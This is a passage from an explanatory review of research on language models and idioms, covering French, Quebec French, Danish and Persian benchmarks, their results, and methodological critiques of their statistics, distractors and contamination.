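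Bonial and colleagues argue that people do better because they can draw on a lifetime of experience, including what happens to wet cables. GPT-4o matched the majority answer of three human annotators 58% of the time, while the annotators matched it 80.6% of the time on average. This comparison favors the annotators, because their own answers determined the majority. Two of the three were also authors of the study, and the authors decided which explanations counted as reasonable. Bonial and colleagues call the work exploratory, and ten questions put to two models from 2024 can't show how far a model's understanding of a new phrase extends.

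## French: completing idioms after different amounts of French training text

Kim and colleagues suspected that models learn fewer Korean, Arabic and Turkish idioms because they are trained on less text in those languages. They couldn't check this, because outsiders can't change the training data of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. Noel and colleagues wrote a test of French idioms called EIFFEL and ran it on 12 released models. To check the effect of training text directly, they then trained seven small models on text with different shares of French.

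### 602 idioms in three groups

EIFFEL groups its 602 idioms by how closely each one matches an English idiom. For 88 of them, English has the same phrase word for word, except sometimes for a modifier. For example, *ne pas juger un livre à sa couverture* is "not to judge a book by its cover". Another 100 have a similar English counterpart with one noun or verb phrase changed, such as *confondre les torchons et les serviettes* ("to mix up the hand towels and the towels") for "to mix apples and oranges". The other 414 have a quite different English counterpart or none. *Se prendre un râteau* ("to get hit with a rake"), for example, means to be rejected. This group also includes *quand les poules auront des dents* ("when chickens have teeth"), which means the same as "when pigs fly" but has a different noun and verb.

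A model that knows English and can translate might complete the 88 idioms that match English ones word for word without having seen them in French. Translating would lead it to wrong answers on the 100 that are only similar to English idioms, and knowing English would help little with the rest.

One of the similar idioms is *rater le coche*. Someone who has let an opportunity slip has *raté le coche*, "missed the carriage", where an English speaker has "missed the boat". The test hides *le coche* and gives the model four options:

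- *le coche*, the right answer
- *le bateau* ("the boat"), a literal translation of the English idiom
- a French expression close in meaning to *le coche*
- a French translation of an English word close to "boat"

The French idiom *couper les ponts* literally means "to cut bridges", while the English equivalent is "to burn bridges". The two options based on the English idiom are *brûler* and *cramer*, which both mean "to burn".

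*Raté le bateau* ("missed the boat") is good French if someone literally missed a boat. To rule out such readings, the researchers wrote a sentence of context for each idiom by hand. If the context is about a lost opportunity, the phrase makes sense only as a translation of the English idiom.

### Choosing the gap and the wrong answers

In the similar group, the gap always covers the words that differ from English. In the other two groups, the researchers looked for a noun phrase to hide, including its article and adjectives, since these can reveal the noun's gender.

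If an idiom had several noun phrases, the researchers removed the one that offered the most plausible wrong answers. They found these answers with CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT. It represents each word as a list of numbers (an embedding), and words used in similar ways get similar lists, so a program can find the 15 nearest neighbours of any word. For example, *être au pied du mur* ("to be at the foot of the wall") means to be trapped. The neighbours of *pied* include the French words for knee, leg and toes, which sound more natural in the phrase than neighbours of *mur* such as ceiling and corridor, so the gap falls on *pied*.

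The researchers took the distractors in the word-for-word and different groups from the same neighbours. They dropped words with the wrong part of speech or the wrong sense and made the rest agree grammatically with the sentence. Where the neighbours were poor, the researchers relied on intuition. For *tout vient à point à qui sait attendre* ("everything comes in time to those who know how to wait"), nearly all the neighbours were forms of *attendre* ("to wait"), so they added options such as *mariner* ("to marinate").

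All four options are grammatical and several are close in meaning, so the model has to know which words French speakers conventionally use, just as English speakers say "strong tea". EIFFEL doesn't test whether the model knows what the idiom means.

### Released models on translated tests and on EIFFEL

Noel and colleagues tested only base models, which have not been trained as chatbots. Gaperon, Lucie and CroissantLLM are French-focused, while Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma learned mostly from English. EuroLLM and Apertus are in between, trained on less English than Llama and Gemma but also on much less French than the French-focused models. The table compares scores on EIFFEL with those on a French translation of HellaSwag, in which a model picks the best ending to a passage.

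| Model | HellaSwag in French | EIFFEL overall | Word-for-word | Similar | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM 1.3B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Gaperon 1B | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Gaperon 8B | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
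| Lucie 7B | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

On French translations of both ARC Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), Llama 3 1B scores 0.29 and CroissantLLM 0.28. On EIFFEL, Llama 3 1B scores 0.66 and CroissantLLM 0.95. Judging by the published figures, the overall EIFFEL score is the plain average of its three groups of idioms, so the 88 in the word-for-word group count as much as the 414 in the different group. If every idiom counted equally, Llama 3 1B would score about 0.62.

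Gemma 2 9B has the best French HellaSwag score of the mid-sized models, but it scores only 0.81 on the 100 idioms in the "similar" group, compared with 0.94 for Gaperon 8B. That is a difference of 13 idioms, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The evidence from the "different" group is firmer because the group is four times as large. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.86 on it and Gaperon 8B scores 0.95, with a margin of about 4 points.

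Translation may explain why the standard tests miss these differences. A French version of an American exam question covers the same material, so a model that learned the subject from English text keeps its advantage. Training on text paired with its translation may also help models on these tests. The EuroLLM models were trained on eight to ten times as much English as French, but their training emphasised translation, and they do better on the translated tests than French-focused models of similar size. Noel and colleagues compare this with the results in *MuBench*, for which Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small English–Chinese models with varying proportions of each language and of translated text.

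Noel and colleagues also tested models on INCLUDE, whose French questions come from original French documents. On its culturally sensitive questions, Gaperon 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 6 points, but Lucie only matched Llama. Some of the French questions have little to do with France, such as one about the number of countries in Africa.

The French-focused models' EIFFEL scores may not come from their French text, because the released models also differ in size, data quality and total training text. For several of them, the share of French isn't public. *QFrBLiMa* (2026), a test of Quebec French, lists it as undisclosed for Llama 3.1. Two members of the EIFFEL team, Olivier Gouvert and Julie Hunter, also helped develop Lucie, which is a possible conflict of interest. The French-focused models' advantage doesn't extend to every idiom test. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect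 Gap* (2025) found none of them, including Lucie and CroissantLLM, among the best performers on its French idiom questions.

### Seven models with different shares of French

To isolate the effect of French text, Noel and colleagues trained seven models with the Llama 3.2 1B design, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. The English came from a collection called FineWeb and the French from its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. Similar programs had filtered both collections, so the text in the two languages should be of roughly similar quality. All seven models also used the same tokenizer, whose developers had built its list of 128,000 tokens from equal amounts of French and English, along with other languages and computer code. Using one tokenizer avoids a complication of the Brazilian comparison, where the token list changed along with the training text.

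The team chose ratios of 1:100 and 1:20 as its guess at the lowest and highest French shares in mainstream models. It gives a ratio of 1:2 for Gaperon. The second column of the table shows the amount of French text, calculated from the ratios.

| French to English | French tokens (billions) | EIFFEL overall | Word-for-word | Similar | Different | HellaSwag in French | HellaSwag in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
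| No French | 0 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 1:100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 1:20 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 1:2 | 33 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1:1 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2:1 | 67 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| All French | 100 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

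The model trained without dedicated French text scores 0.35, somewhat above the chance level of 0.25. This is probably because some options are more probable than others in any sentence, and because some French appears in English web pages. The model isn't translating from English, since it does no better on idioms that match their English equivalents word for word than on those that differ.

Scores rise steeply with the first few billion French tokens. The model trained on 1 billion gets half the answers right, and the one trained on 5 billion gets 71%. Beyond 50 billion, more French makes no clear difference. Adding French lowers English scores only slightly at first. On the English HellaSwag, the 1:2 model scores 2 points below the model trained only on English.

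Noel and colleagues conclude that performance drops once French makes up less than a third of the text, and they call a third a "tipping point". They trained no model between the ratios 1:20 and 1:2, so we can't locate such a point from their data. The French text increases about sevenfold between those two ratios, and the score could climb gradually the whole way. The score rose 21 points from 1:100 to 1:20, a fivefold increase in French, but only 14 points from 1:20 to 1:2. This looks more like a curve that flattens than a threshold.

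The team had the resources to train each model only once, and a second run at the same ratio would score slightly differently because training starts from random numbers. That variation hardly matters for the large gains at the low end, but it does for the last four models. With 602 idioms, the margin of error for a difference between 0.85 and 0.89 is about 4 points before counting any variation between runs. The 2:1 model, which scored highest, also differed from the others in that its training began with 500 warm-up steps. So there is no good evidence that a 2:1 mixture teaches idioms better than French alone.

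Language models seem to need much less text to learn grammar than to learn idioms. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small models on 100 million words of invented family conversations in English and a second language, with three runs for each condition. When they varied the mixture for Spanish and Chinese, models trained on even a small share of the second language scored fairly high on grammar and on judging which words are similar. The 1:100 model in the French experiment was trained on about ten times as much French as the total text used for each of Zeng's models, and still got only half the idioms right. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but a simple explanation is that verb endings and common words recur in almost every conversation, while any one idiom turns up only now and then.

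The experiment supports that explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody counted the idioms in the training text. Noel and colleagues chose web text because they assumed it would contain idioms in passing. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) sorted idioms into five groups by how often they appeared in older text of the kind models train on. For French, the developers of CroissantLLM released the exact text used at every training step, along with saved copies of the model (*CroissantLLM*, 2024). Researchers could use these to check how many times *raté le coche* had appeared in training before the model began to choose the phrase.

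### The share of French and the amount of French

Every model in the experiment was trained on 100 billion tokens, so a model with a larger share of French also had more French text and less English. The scores can't show which of these changes mattered. Noel and colleagues acknowledge that 5% of four trillion tokens may not be equivalent to 5% of 30 trillion.

A rough calculation suggests that the amount of French training text matters a good deal. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to QFrBLiMa, and *ATLAS* (2025), a study of how multilingual models improve with more data, puts the non-English share at only 8%, which would be about 1.2 trillion tokens. If a tenth of those were French, Llama was trained on 120 billion tokens of French, more than the all-French model was trained on in total. Both models score 0.89 on EIFFEL. Llama is also about eight times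 as large, which may have helped it retain more.

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, show how to separate the two. In more than 300 training runs they varied both the mixture of languages and the total text, from 5 to 100 billion tokens. They measured how well a model predicted new text in a given language, and worked out how many tokens a model trained on that language alone would need to do equally well. Dividing this number by the total gives an effective share:

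effective share = (equivalent tokens in that language alone) / (total tokens)

In an invented example, a model reads 100 billion tokens, of which 5 billion are French, and predicts French as well as a French-only model trained on 8 billion. Its effective share of French is 8%, and the extra 3 points come from text in other languages. Guo's team found that this benefit shrinks as the language's own share or the total amount of text grows. They measured prediction in general, so we don't know whether idioms behave the same way.

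*Double Trouble* (2026), a study of small bilingual models, suggests a simpler check. It compares an English-only model with a bilingual one that read the same amount of English plus an equal amount of text in another language, and separately compares models with the same total training. An EIFFEL version of this check could hold French at 5 billion tokens and vary only the English. If the score stayed at about 0.71, that would indicate that it depends on the amount of French.

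The newer Luciole models, from the same French project as Lucie, also don't show whether the share or the amount of French in the training text matters more. Noel and colleagues mention that their EIFFEL results point the same way, but give no scores. According to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-1B-Base*, the 1B model was trained on about 5 trillion tokens, 30.4% of them French, so both its share and its amount of French are high.

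### Help and interference from English

English helps a model that has read only a little French. The 1:20 model scores 0.78 on idioms that match English word for word and 0.66 on those that differ, and Llama 3 1B scores 0.80 and 0.59. The matching idioms do not seem to be easier in themselves, since the all-French model scores 0.91 on both groups. The advantage nearly disappears by the 1:2 ratio, in line with Guo's finding that a language depends less on other languages as its share of the training text grows. The 12-point gap for the 1:20 model is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 10 points, because there are only 88 matching idioms.

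To see how often English causes errors, Noel and colleagues counted models' wrong answers on an early version of the similar group, and how many of those were the literal translation. A model that picked its wrong answers at random would choose the translation in a third of its errors, because the translation is one of three distractors.

| Model | Errors | Literal translations | Share of errors |
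|---|---|---|---|
| No French | 77 | 28 | 36% |
| 1:100 | 65 | 25 | 38% |
| 1:20 | 36 | 14 | 39% |
| 1:2 | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 1:1 | 17 | 9 | 53% |
| 2:1 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| All French | 13 | 5 | 38% |

The errors of the models trained on little or no French are close to random, so these models seem not to know the idioms. The all-French model's errors are also close to random, as expected if it knows no English to translate from. Only the three models trained on plenty of both languages prefer the literal translation, which accounts for 25 of their 40 errors. Noel and colleagues suggest that these models fall back on literal translation when they haven't learned an idiom.

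Released models show the same tendency, though the error counts are small. Literal translations accounted for seven of Lucie's eight errors, 15 of Gemma 2 9B's 23, and about half of Llama 3 1B's 45.

People also confuse idioms across languages. O'Reilly, Onysko and colleagues (2025), in *High ceilings and ingenuine allies*, asked university-age students to explain 100 difficult English idioms. The German speakers among them mistook some of the idioms for equivalents of similar-looking German ones.

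Still, a model can be good at French idioms even if a high percentage of its errors are translation errors. In the controlled experiment, the number of translation errors fell from 28 in the model with no French to 8 or 9 in the three models with plenty of both languages. The percentage rose because their other errors fell faster. Lucie would rank as the most anglicised of the released models by percentage alone, though it made fewer errors than nearly all of them.

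It is unclear how far this pattern extends beyond French and English, which are related and share many idioms. In a language whose idioms have few English counterparts, a model would gain less from translation and might be misled by it less often. ATLAS measured how much training on one language helps or hinders another across 38 languages, and a similar comparison for idioms could test this.

### High scores and the multiple-choice format

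EIFFEL is too easy to rank the best models. CroissantLLM, Gaperon 8B and Apertus 70B all score 0.95, though Apertus has over 50 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM. A model with that score misses only about 30 idioms, and a difference of a point or two between such models is within the margin of error. Noel and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the test still separates mid-sized models by up to 13 points on similar idioms. It is also useful early in training, when small models still score near chance on harder tests.

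Native speakers wrote and corrected the items, but the results include no scores from a separate group of French speakers, so it's hard to say how 0.95 compares with an ordinary adult's score. O'Reilly and colleagues cite an earlier multiple-choice test in which native Dutch speakers recognised the meanings of 88% of 110 Dutch idioms. If French speakers did about as well on EIFFEL, the best models would already be scoring higher than they do.

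The high scores are also partly due to the multiple-choice format, because recognising *le coche* among four options is easier than producing it. Similarly, in the six-language study, GPT-4o chose the right meaning for most of the idioms it couldn't complete.

Noel and colleagues decided against having models write the missing words freely, for three reasons. Nearly all the tests they wanted to compare with EIFFEL are multiple-choice. Their context sentences rule out the literal reading of the distractors but not every other sensible ending, so a model could write good French and still be marked wrong. Telling the model to finish with an idiom would partly test how well it follows instructions, which base models do poorly.

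The second problem is the hardest to avoid, since it also affects cloze tests that accept only one word. Researchers could get around it by judging free writing as a whole instead of looking for a particular phrase. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) does this for English, French and Chinese, with separate measures of how natural a model's vocabulary and grammar are. Such measures could show that a model's French sounds anglicised, but not which idioms it lacks.

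## Quebec French: regional idioms and regional words compared

EIFFEL tests idioms that people use in France, but Quebec has many of its own. In Quebec, *attache ta tuque avec de la broche* ("fasten your toque with wire", a toque being a knitted hat) means "brace yourself". People in France would say *attache ta ceinture* ("buckle your seatbelt"). In *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, a team at Université Laval in Quebec City tested 111 language models on the meanings of Quebec idioms, idioms from France (Metropolitan French) and single Quebec words. If models do about as badly on single words as on whole expressions, the difficulty may lie more in rare vocabulary than in phrases themselves.

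### Ten definitions to choose from

The test covers 4,633 Quebec expressions, 171 Quebec words and 4,938 Metropolitan expressions. The Quebec expressions come mainly from scanned print dictionaries. The words come from five web pages, mostly guides for visitors and newcomers, and include *Tiguidou!*, said of something that went extremely well. For each item, the prompt lists ten definitions without an example sentence, and the model must reply with only the number of the correct one, counting from zero. Random guessing scores 10% on average.

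GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the nine wrong definitions for each item. Its instructions contained the right definition and asked for another that was "believable, but wrong". A program then measured how similar the two were:

similarity = 0.470 × BERTScore + 0.353 × BLEU + 0.176 × ROUGE

BLEU and ROUGE count the words and word sequences that two texts share. BERTScore compares embeddings, so it also credits words with similar meanings. If the weighted total exceeded 0.45, the program discarded the distractor and a larger model, GPT-4.1, wrote a new one. The temperature rose by 0.1 with each new attempt, up to 1.6. The team chose the weights and the limit by trial and error, checked the remaining distractors by hand and put the right definition in a random position.

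The automatic filter has little margin for error. For an expression meaning "to be angry, furious", it rejected the equivalent "to be seized with great anger or fury" with a score of 0.456. A paraphrase that shared slightly fewer words would have passed, leaving two right answers unless a reviewer noticed, and there were nearly 88,000 distractors to review. High temperatures can instead make distractors too easy to rule out. For an expression about showing off in front of a girl, the method produced a definition about preparing the soil of a vegetable garden. Few idioms mean anything so specific, so a model could probably reject it without knowing the expression.

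Dictionary editors wrote the right definitions and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a tested model might also tell them apart by style. The researchers acknowledge this and suspect that OpenAI's models would be best at it. The scores show no obvious sign of this advantage, since several Claude models did better than any OpenAI model. GPT-4o mini, which wrote most of the wrong options, scored lower on Quebec expressions than most of OpenAI's other models. Scoring the options without the expression, as Holtzman and colleagues did with other tests, would check this more directly.

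### Metropolitan French ahead

The researchers compared each model's scores on the two sets of expressions and counted a difference as significant only if chance would produce it less than one time in a thousand. By that standard, 73 models did better on Metropolitan expressions, 10 did better on Quebec ones, and 28 showed no significant difference.

The ten exceptions provide little evidence about Quebec French because nine of them scored below 20% on both sets. The tenth, a reasoning version of Qwen3 235B, scored 64% on Quebec expressions and 56% on Metropolitan ones. Most of the 28 models with no difference also scored close to chance on both sets. Of the models that scored above 20% on either set, all did significantly better on Metropolitan expressions except the Qwen model and two versions of Kimi K2, a large open model from China.

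The table shows a selection of the scores, in percent.

| Model | Quebec words | Quebec expressions | Metropolitan expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.42 | 95.38 | 99.01 |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.91 | 90.09 | 98.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.07 | 80.71 | 99.13 |
| Kimi K2 | 85.38 | 82.82 | 82.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.64 | 73.88 | 92.57 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 74.85 | 53.87 | 81.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 53.22 | 48.50 | 72.24 |
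| Chocolatine 2 14B | 12.28 | 11.33 | 72.09 |
| Lucie 7B | 7.60 | 10.12 | 11.14 |
| CroissantLLM 1.3B | 9.36 | 10.58 | 9.68 |

Proprietary models averaged 83% on Quebec expressions, while open models averaged 35% even with the weakest group excluded. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to training data, since companies train their models on much larger and more varied text, which probably includes Quebec websites, novels and news. Model size also matters. Most of the open models were small because the team's hardware could run only models of up to about 32 billion parameters, but three larger ones, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Command A, each scored about 83%, the same as the proprietary average.

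The study has no scores from speakers in Quebec or France, though the team plans to collect some. Part of the gap could come from rare dictionary entries that ordinary Quebecers don't know. But some of the items may not be regional. *A Set of Quebec-French Corpus of Regional Expressions and Terms* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gave *être à cheval sur les principes* ("to be on horseback about principles", to stick to them strictly) as its example of a Quebec expression, but people in France use it too. Shared items like this make the Quebec set easier for a model that knows only Metropolitan French, so they would hide part of the gap.

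### Scores at or below chance

For comparison, a program that picked answers at random scored 12.28% on the Quebec words and 9.93% on the Quebec expressions. The researchers grouped together 40 models that did no better than this program on at least one of the two sets. They think training on standard French led these models to choose definitions that would be plausible in France but are wrong in Quebec.

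Most of the 40 models were not really below chance. With only 171 words, a model that guesses will usually score between about 5.5% and 14.5%. The random program got 21 words right instead of the expected 17, which made the baseline too high. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B is among the 40 because it scored 9.36% on words, but it scored 20.14% on expressions, twice the chance level.

The 4,633 expressions give a more precise measure, with a margin of error of less than one point for scores near 10%. Only nine models scored clearly below chance on them.

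| Model | Quebec expressions | Metropolitan expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.18 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| OLMo 2 32B, chatbot version | 3.95 | 1.70 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 5.42 | 5.55 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.15 | 4.09 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 6.65 | 53.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chatbot version | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 8.29 | 7.51 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.72 | 9.48 |

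If knowledge of standard French had misled these models, they should have done well on the Metropolitan expressions, but only GPT-oss 20B did. The other eight scored below 10%, and six of them did worse than on the Quebec expressions. The distractors are also poorly suited to misleading a model that relies on standard French, because GPT-4o mini wasn't instructed to write what a French reader would take the expression to mean.

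Failure to answer in the required format explains most of these scores better than a preference for one position, since a model that always answers "0" would still be right about 10% of the time. To score far below that, a model has to give many unusable answers or be wrong in a systematic way. The numbering could cause systematic errors because it starts at 0. A model that counts from one will answer "3" when it means the third definition, but "3" stands for the fourth. It would be wrong whenever it knew the answer, so if it knew 60% of the expressions and guessed the rest, it would score about 4%. The more it knew, the lower it would score, which would explain why some models did worst on Metropolitan French. The researchers could check this by counting the answers that were unreadable or one place off.

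The published results list Aya Expanse 8B twice with very different scores, which is the clearest sign of a technical problem. One entry has 9.37% on Quebec expressions and 0.00% on Metropolitan ones, and the other has 34.08% and 67.33%. Guessing would get about 490 of the 4,938 Metropolitan questions right, so ignorance of French can't explain a score of zero.

Scores near 10% can have the same cause. Lucie 7B and CroissantLLM chose the right words for about 95% of EIFFEL's French idioms, where they only had to give those words the highest probability. Here they had to reply with a number, and they scored at chance even on Metropolitan expressions. A model can know an idiom's wording without its meaning, but it's unlikely to know almost all the wordings and none of the meanings. Lucie's Metropolitan score therefore suggests that it couldn't do the task, though the researchers cite its result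 as evidence that training on French from France doesn't help with Quebec idioms.

*QFrBLiMa*, a 2026 test from the same university, measured how much the answer format matters. Models had to pick the Quebec sentence from each of 1,205 pairs that differed only in one regional term, such as *puzzle* in France and *casse-tête* in Quebec. They judged each pair twice, once in each order. Mistral NeMo 12B, Qwen3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B chose sentence A between 82% and 92% of the time, whatever it contained. They were right in both orders on only 7% to 12% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Llama 3.1 8B gave malformed answers about 7% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was right in both orders on 93.5% of pairs, so the task is manageable.

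Chocolatine 2, an open model with extra training in French, seems to give the strongest support for the researchers' view. It scored 72% on Metropolitan expressions, so it could evidently follow the format, but only 11% on Quebec ones. But Qwen2.5 32B had almost the same Metropolitan score and got 48.5% on Quebec expressions, so dialect alone can't easily explain Chocolatine 2's fall to chance.

### Single words and whole phrases

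On average, a model's scores on Quebec words and Quebec expressions differed by only 5.5 points. The expressions are about five words long, so if length or grammar were the main problem, the expressions should have been much harder than the words. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in regional and cultural knowledge. If they are right, some failures on idiom tests reflect a general lack of rare vocabulary, and a model might do no better on an equally rare single word.

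The average makes the two sets look more alike than they are, because it includes dozens of models that couldn't do the task and scored about 10% on both. All 27 models that scored above 80% on both sets did better on words, by an average of 6.7 points. Proprietary models averaged 91% on words and 83% on expressions, so their error rate was nearly twice as high on expressions (about 17%) as on words (about 9%).

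The word set is also small. With 171 items, the margin of error is about 4 points either way at a score of 91%, and about 7.5 points at 50%. Testing more models doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because they all answered the same questions. Results varied widely in the middle of the ranking, where Command R+ did 23 points better on words than on expressions, while the chatbot version of Gemma 2 27B did 13 points better on expressions. *COLE* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 23 French tests that includes these two, lists 201 words rather than 171.

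The words are probably more common than the expressions, because guides for visitors tend to list words that a newcomer will hear often, while a dictionary of expressions is meant to be complete. This may be why the words are easier, and expressions of equal frequency might be no harder.

Many expressions also contain regional words. To understand *attache ta tuque avec de la broche*, it helps to know that a *tuque* is a hat and *broche* can mean wire. A model may fail on the phrase because it doesn't know one of these words. Sorting the 4,633 expressions by whether they contain a regional word would show how often this happens.

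Regional vocabulary also includes familiar words with unfamiliar senses, such as two of the five items that models most often got wrong in *QFrBLiMa*. *Pomme de terre* ("potato") is also a Quebec name for a plant that people in France call *airelle ponctuée*, and *chercheur* ("researcher") can mean someone with a particular role in a fire evacuation. These are single terms, but as with idioms, knowing their ordinary meaning doesn't help.

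In the Quebec results, models have trouble with regional words as well as regional phrases, and phrases are somewhat harder for the models that can do the task. It remains unclear whether phrases are harder because they are phrases. A fair test would match words and expressions by how often they occur in Quebec text.

### Danish idioms with no English counterpart

A Danish comparison of words and phrases gave the opposite result. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Explanations of Metaphors* (Pedersen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B explained 75 single words with a metaphorical meaning and 75 idioms. Human experts graded the explanations from 1 (completely wrong) to 4 (correct and complete). Both models explained the idioms better than the single words, presumably because several words offer more clues than one.

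The Danish words are ordinary words used in an unexpected sense. *Sejle* ("to sail") can describe a house in complete chaos, and *mursten* ("brick") a big, heavy book. A model can know these words well and still miss that sense, whereas it may hardly ever have seen *tiguidou*. So the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but together they suggest that a phrase isn't necessarily harder than a word.

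The Danish study was designed mainly to compare 100 items that have no exact English counterpart with 50 that do. Two informants checked the division with native English speakers. Both models did much better on the items with English counterparts. GPT-4o mini got full marks for *brænde alle broer* ("burn all bridges"), but it explained *sejle* as steering skilfully through life's difficulties, almost the reverse of what it means. The models often missed a negative or sarcastic tone. Pedersen and colleagues suspect the models carried meanings over from English, which makes up most of their training text.

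The strict division makes the result more convincing. *Studehandel*, a political bargain in which both sides give up principles, counted as specifically Danish because its English equivalent, "horse trading", names a different animal. Near-matches like this should have made the Danish group easier and narrowed the difference. Both models also did much better when the prompt included an example sentence, as GPT-4o did in the six-language study.

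*The Danish Idiom Dataset* (Sørensen, Nimb and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger multiple-choice test built from 1,000 idioms in a Danish dictionary. Each idiom has the right definition and three wrong ones. Experienced dictionary editors wrote two of the wrong definitions, one literal and one figurative, and the third is the definition of another idiom. For example, *køre med klatten* ("ride with the blob") means to excel at something. *Lexical-Semantic Resources as a Culture-Aware Basis for Benchmarking and Evaluation of LLMs* (Norman, Nimb and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this item in which the literal wrong definition is "ride around with a blob" and the figurative one is reckless driving.

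GPT-4o mini chose the right definition for 75.7% of the idioms when the question used the terms "definition" and "fixed expression". Without those terms, its score fell by about 10 points, mostly because it chose more literal definitions. This drop was larger than the average difference between scores on words and expressions in the Quebec test. Schneidermann, Nimb and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *DAMETA*, a test of 900 Danish metaphors. The literal option misled their models most often unless the prompt described the word as a metaphor. When it did, the figurative option misled them most often.

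A model that chooses a wrong answer may still know the idiom. Sørensen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to explain 100 idioms in its own words, 75 of which it had got wrong at least once in the multiple-choice test. They accepted 73 of the explanations, so at least 48 were for idioms it had previously missed. Most of the idioms it explained worst had no exact English equivalent, consistent with the other Danish study. But it also misinterpreted *have brød i ovnen* ("have bread in the oven") as being busy with a project, although the phrase means being pregnant, much like the English "bun in the oven".

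The model also readily accepted false meanings. The researchers asked it to explain why idioms had meanings they don't have, and only one of 100 answers plainly rejected the false definition. For example, *Ikke have salt til et æg* ("not have salt for an egg") means to have no money, but the model explained why it means to be a bad cook. When asked a yes-or-no question about whether an idiom had the false meaning, the model correctly answered "no" 58 times.

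These results come from a small model released in 2024. Norman and colleagues later ran the multiple-choice test on GPT-4.1, GPT-oss 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their collection has nine Danish tasks, which also cover synonyms and word senses. The idiom task separated the models most, and both open models scored well below GPT-4.1 on it.

### Definitions that the models may have read before

The idioms in the Quebec and Danish tests come from published dictionaries and websites, so models may have read the definitions in training, a problem called contamination. The Laval researchers think this could be a reason for the high scores of proprietary models, but they can't check because the companies don't publish their training data.

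A person can learn an idiom from its dictionary definition, but a model may recognise the definition as familiar text without connecting it to the idiom. In the Quebec test, the right option is a published definition and the nine wrong ones are new, so a model could score well by always picking the most familiar-looking option. The Arabic tests showed that a model can also know what an idiom means without knowing when to use it. The Laval researchers give the example of *lâcher son fou* (to let loose and have fun), which suits a Friday night among friends better than a business meeting.

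Contamination might also exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of French. The Metropolitan set draws partly on Expressio, a public website, whereas the Quebec expressions come mostly from printed books. If the training data included more of the Metropolitan definitions, models would score higher on those questions even if they were equally capable in both dialects. Comparing scores on Quebec items that come from websites with scores on those that come only from books would help show whether this matters.

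The risk has grown since the researchers put the questions and answers online, because developers of newer models may have collected them for training. Most models in the study predate the release, but a high score from a later model could reflect training on the test itself.

Better wrong options would remove part of the problem. The Danish test includes one real definition of another idiom among its wrong options, so at least one of them is as likely as the right answer to look familiar. In the six-language test, all the wrong options are real definitions of other idioms, so recognising the text helps a model much less.

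## Persian: producing fixed phrases and rejecting invented ones

The Quebec and Danish tests took their expressions from dictionaries, so they show whether a model can supply or explain a real phrase, but not whether it can recognize an invented one. Speakers are good at both. Anyone who grew up with English will notice that "the early cat catches the mouse" isn't a proverb, although it makes sense. Cruz's test with made-up Brazilian idioms suggested that a small model is bad at noticing this. *FFE-Hallu* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six larger models on Persian idioms and proverbs. It uses "figurative hallucination" to mean producing or accepting an expression that sounds idiomatic but that nobody uses.

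### Three tasks

The benchmark has 600 items, 200 for each of three tasks:

- **Generation:** the model reads a meaning in Persian and writes an idiom or proverb that expresses it.
- **Translation:** the model reads an English idiom or proverb and writes a Persian one with the same meaning.
- **Detection:** the model reads an invented Persian expression and says whether it is real.

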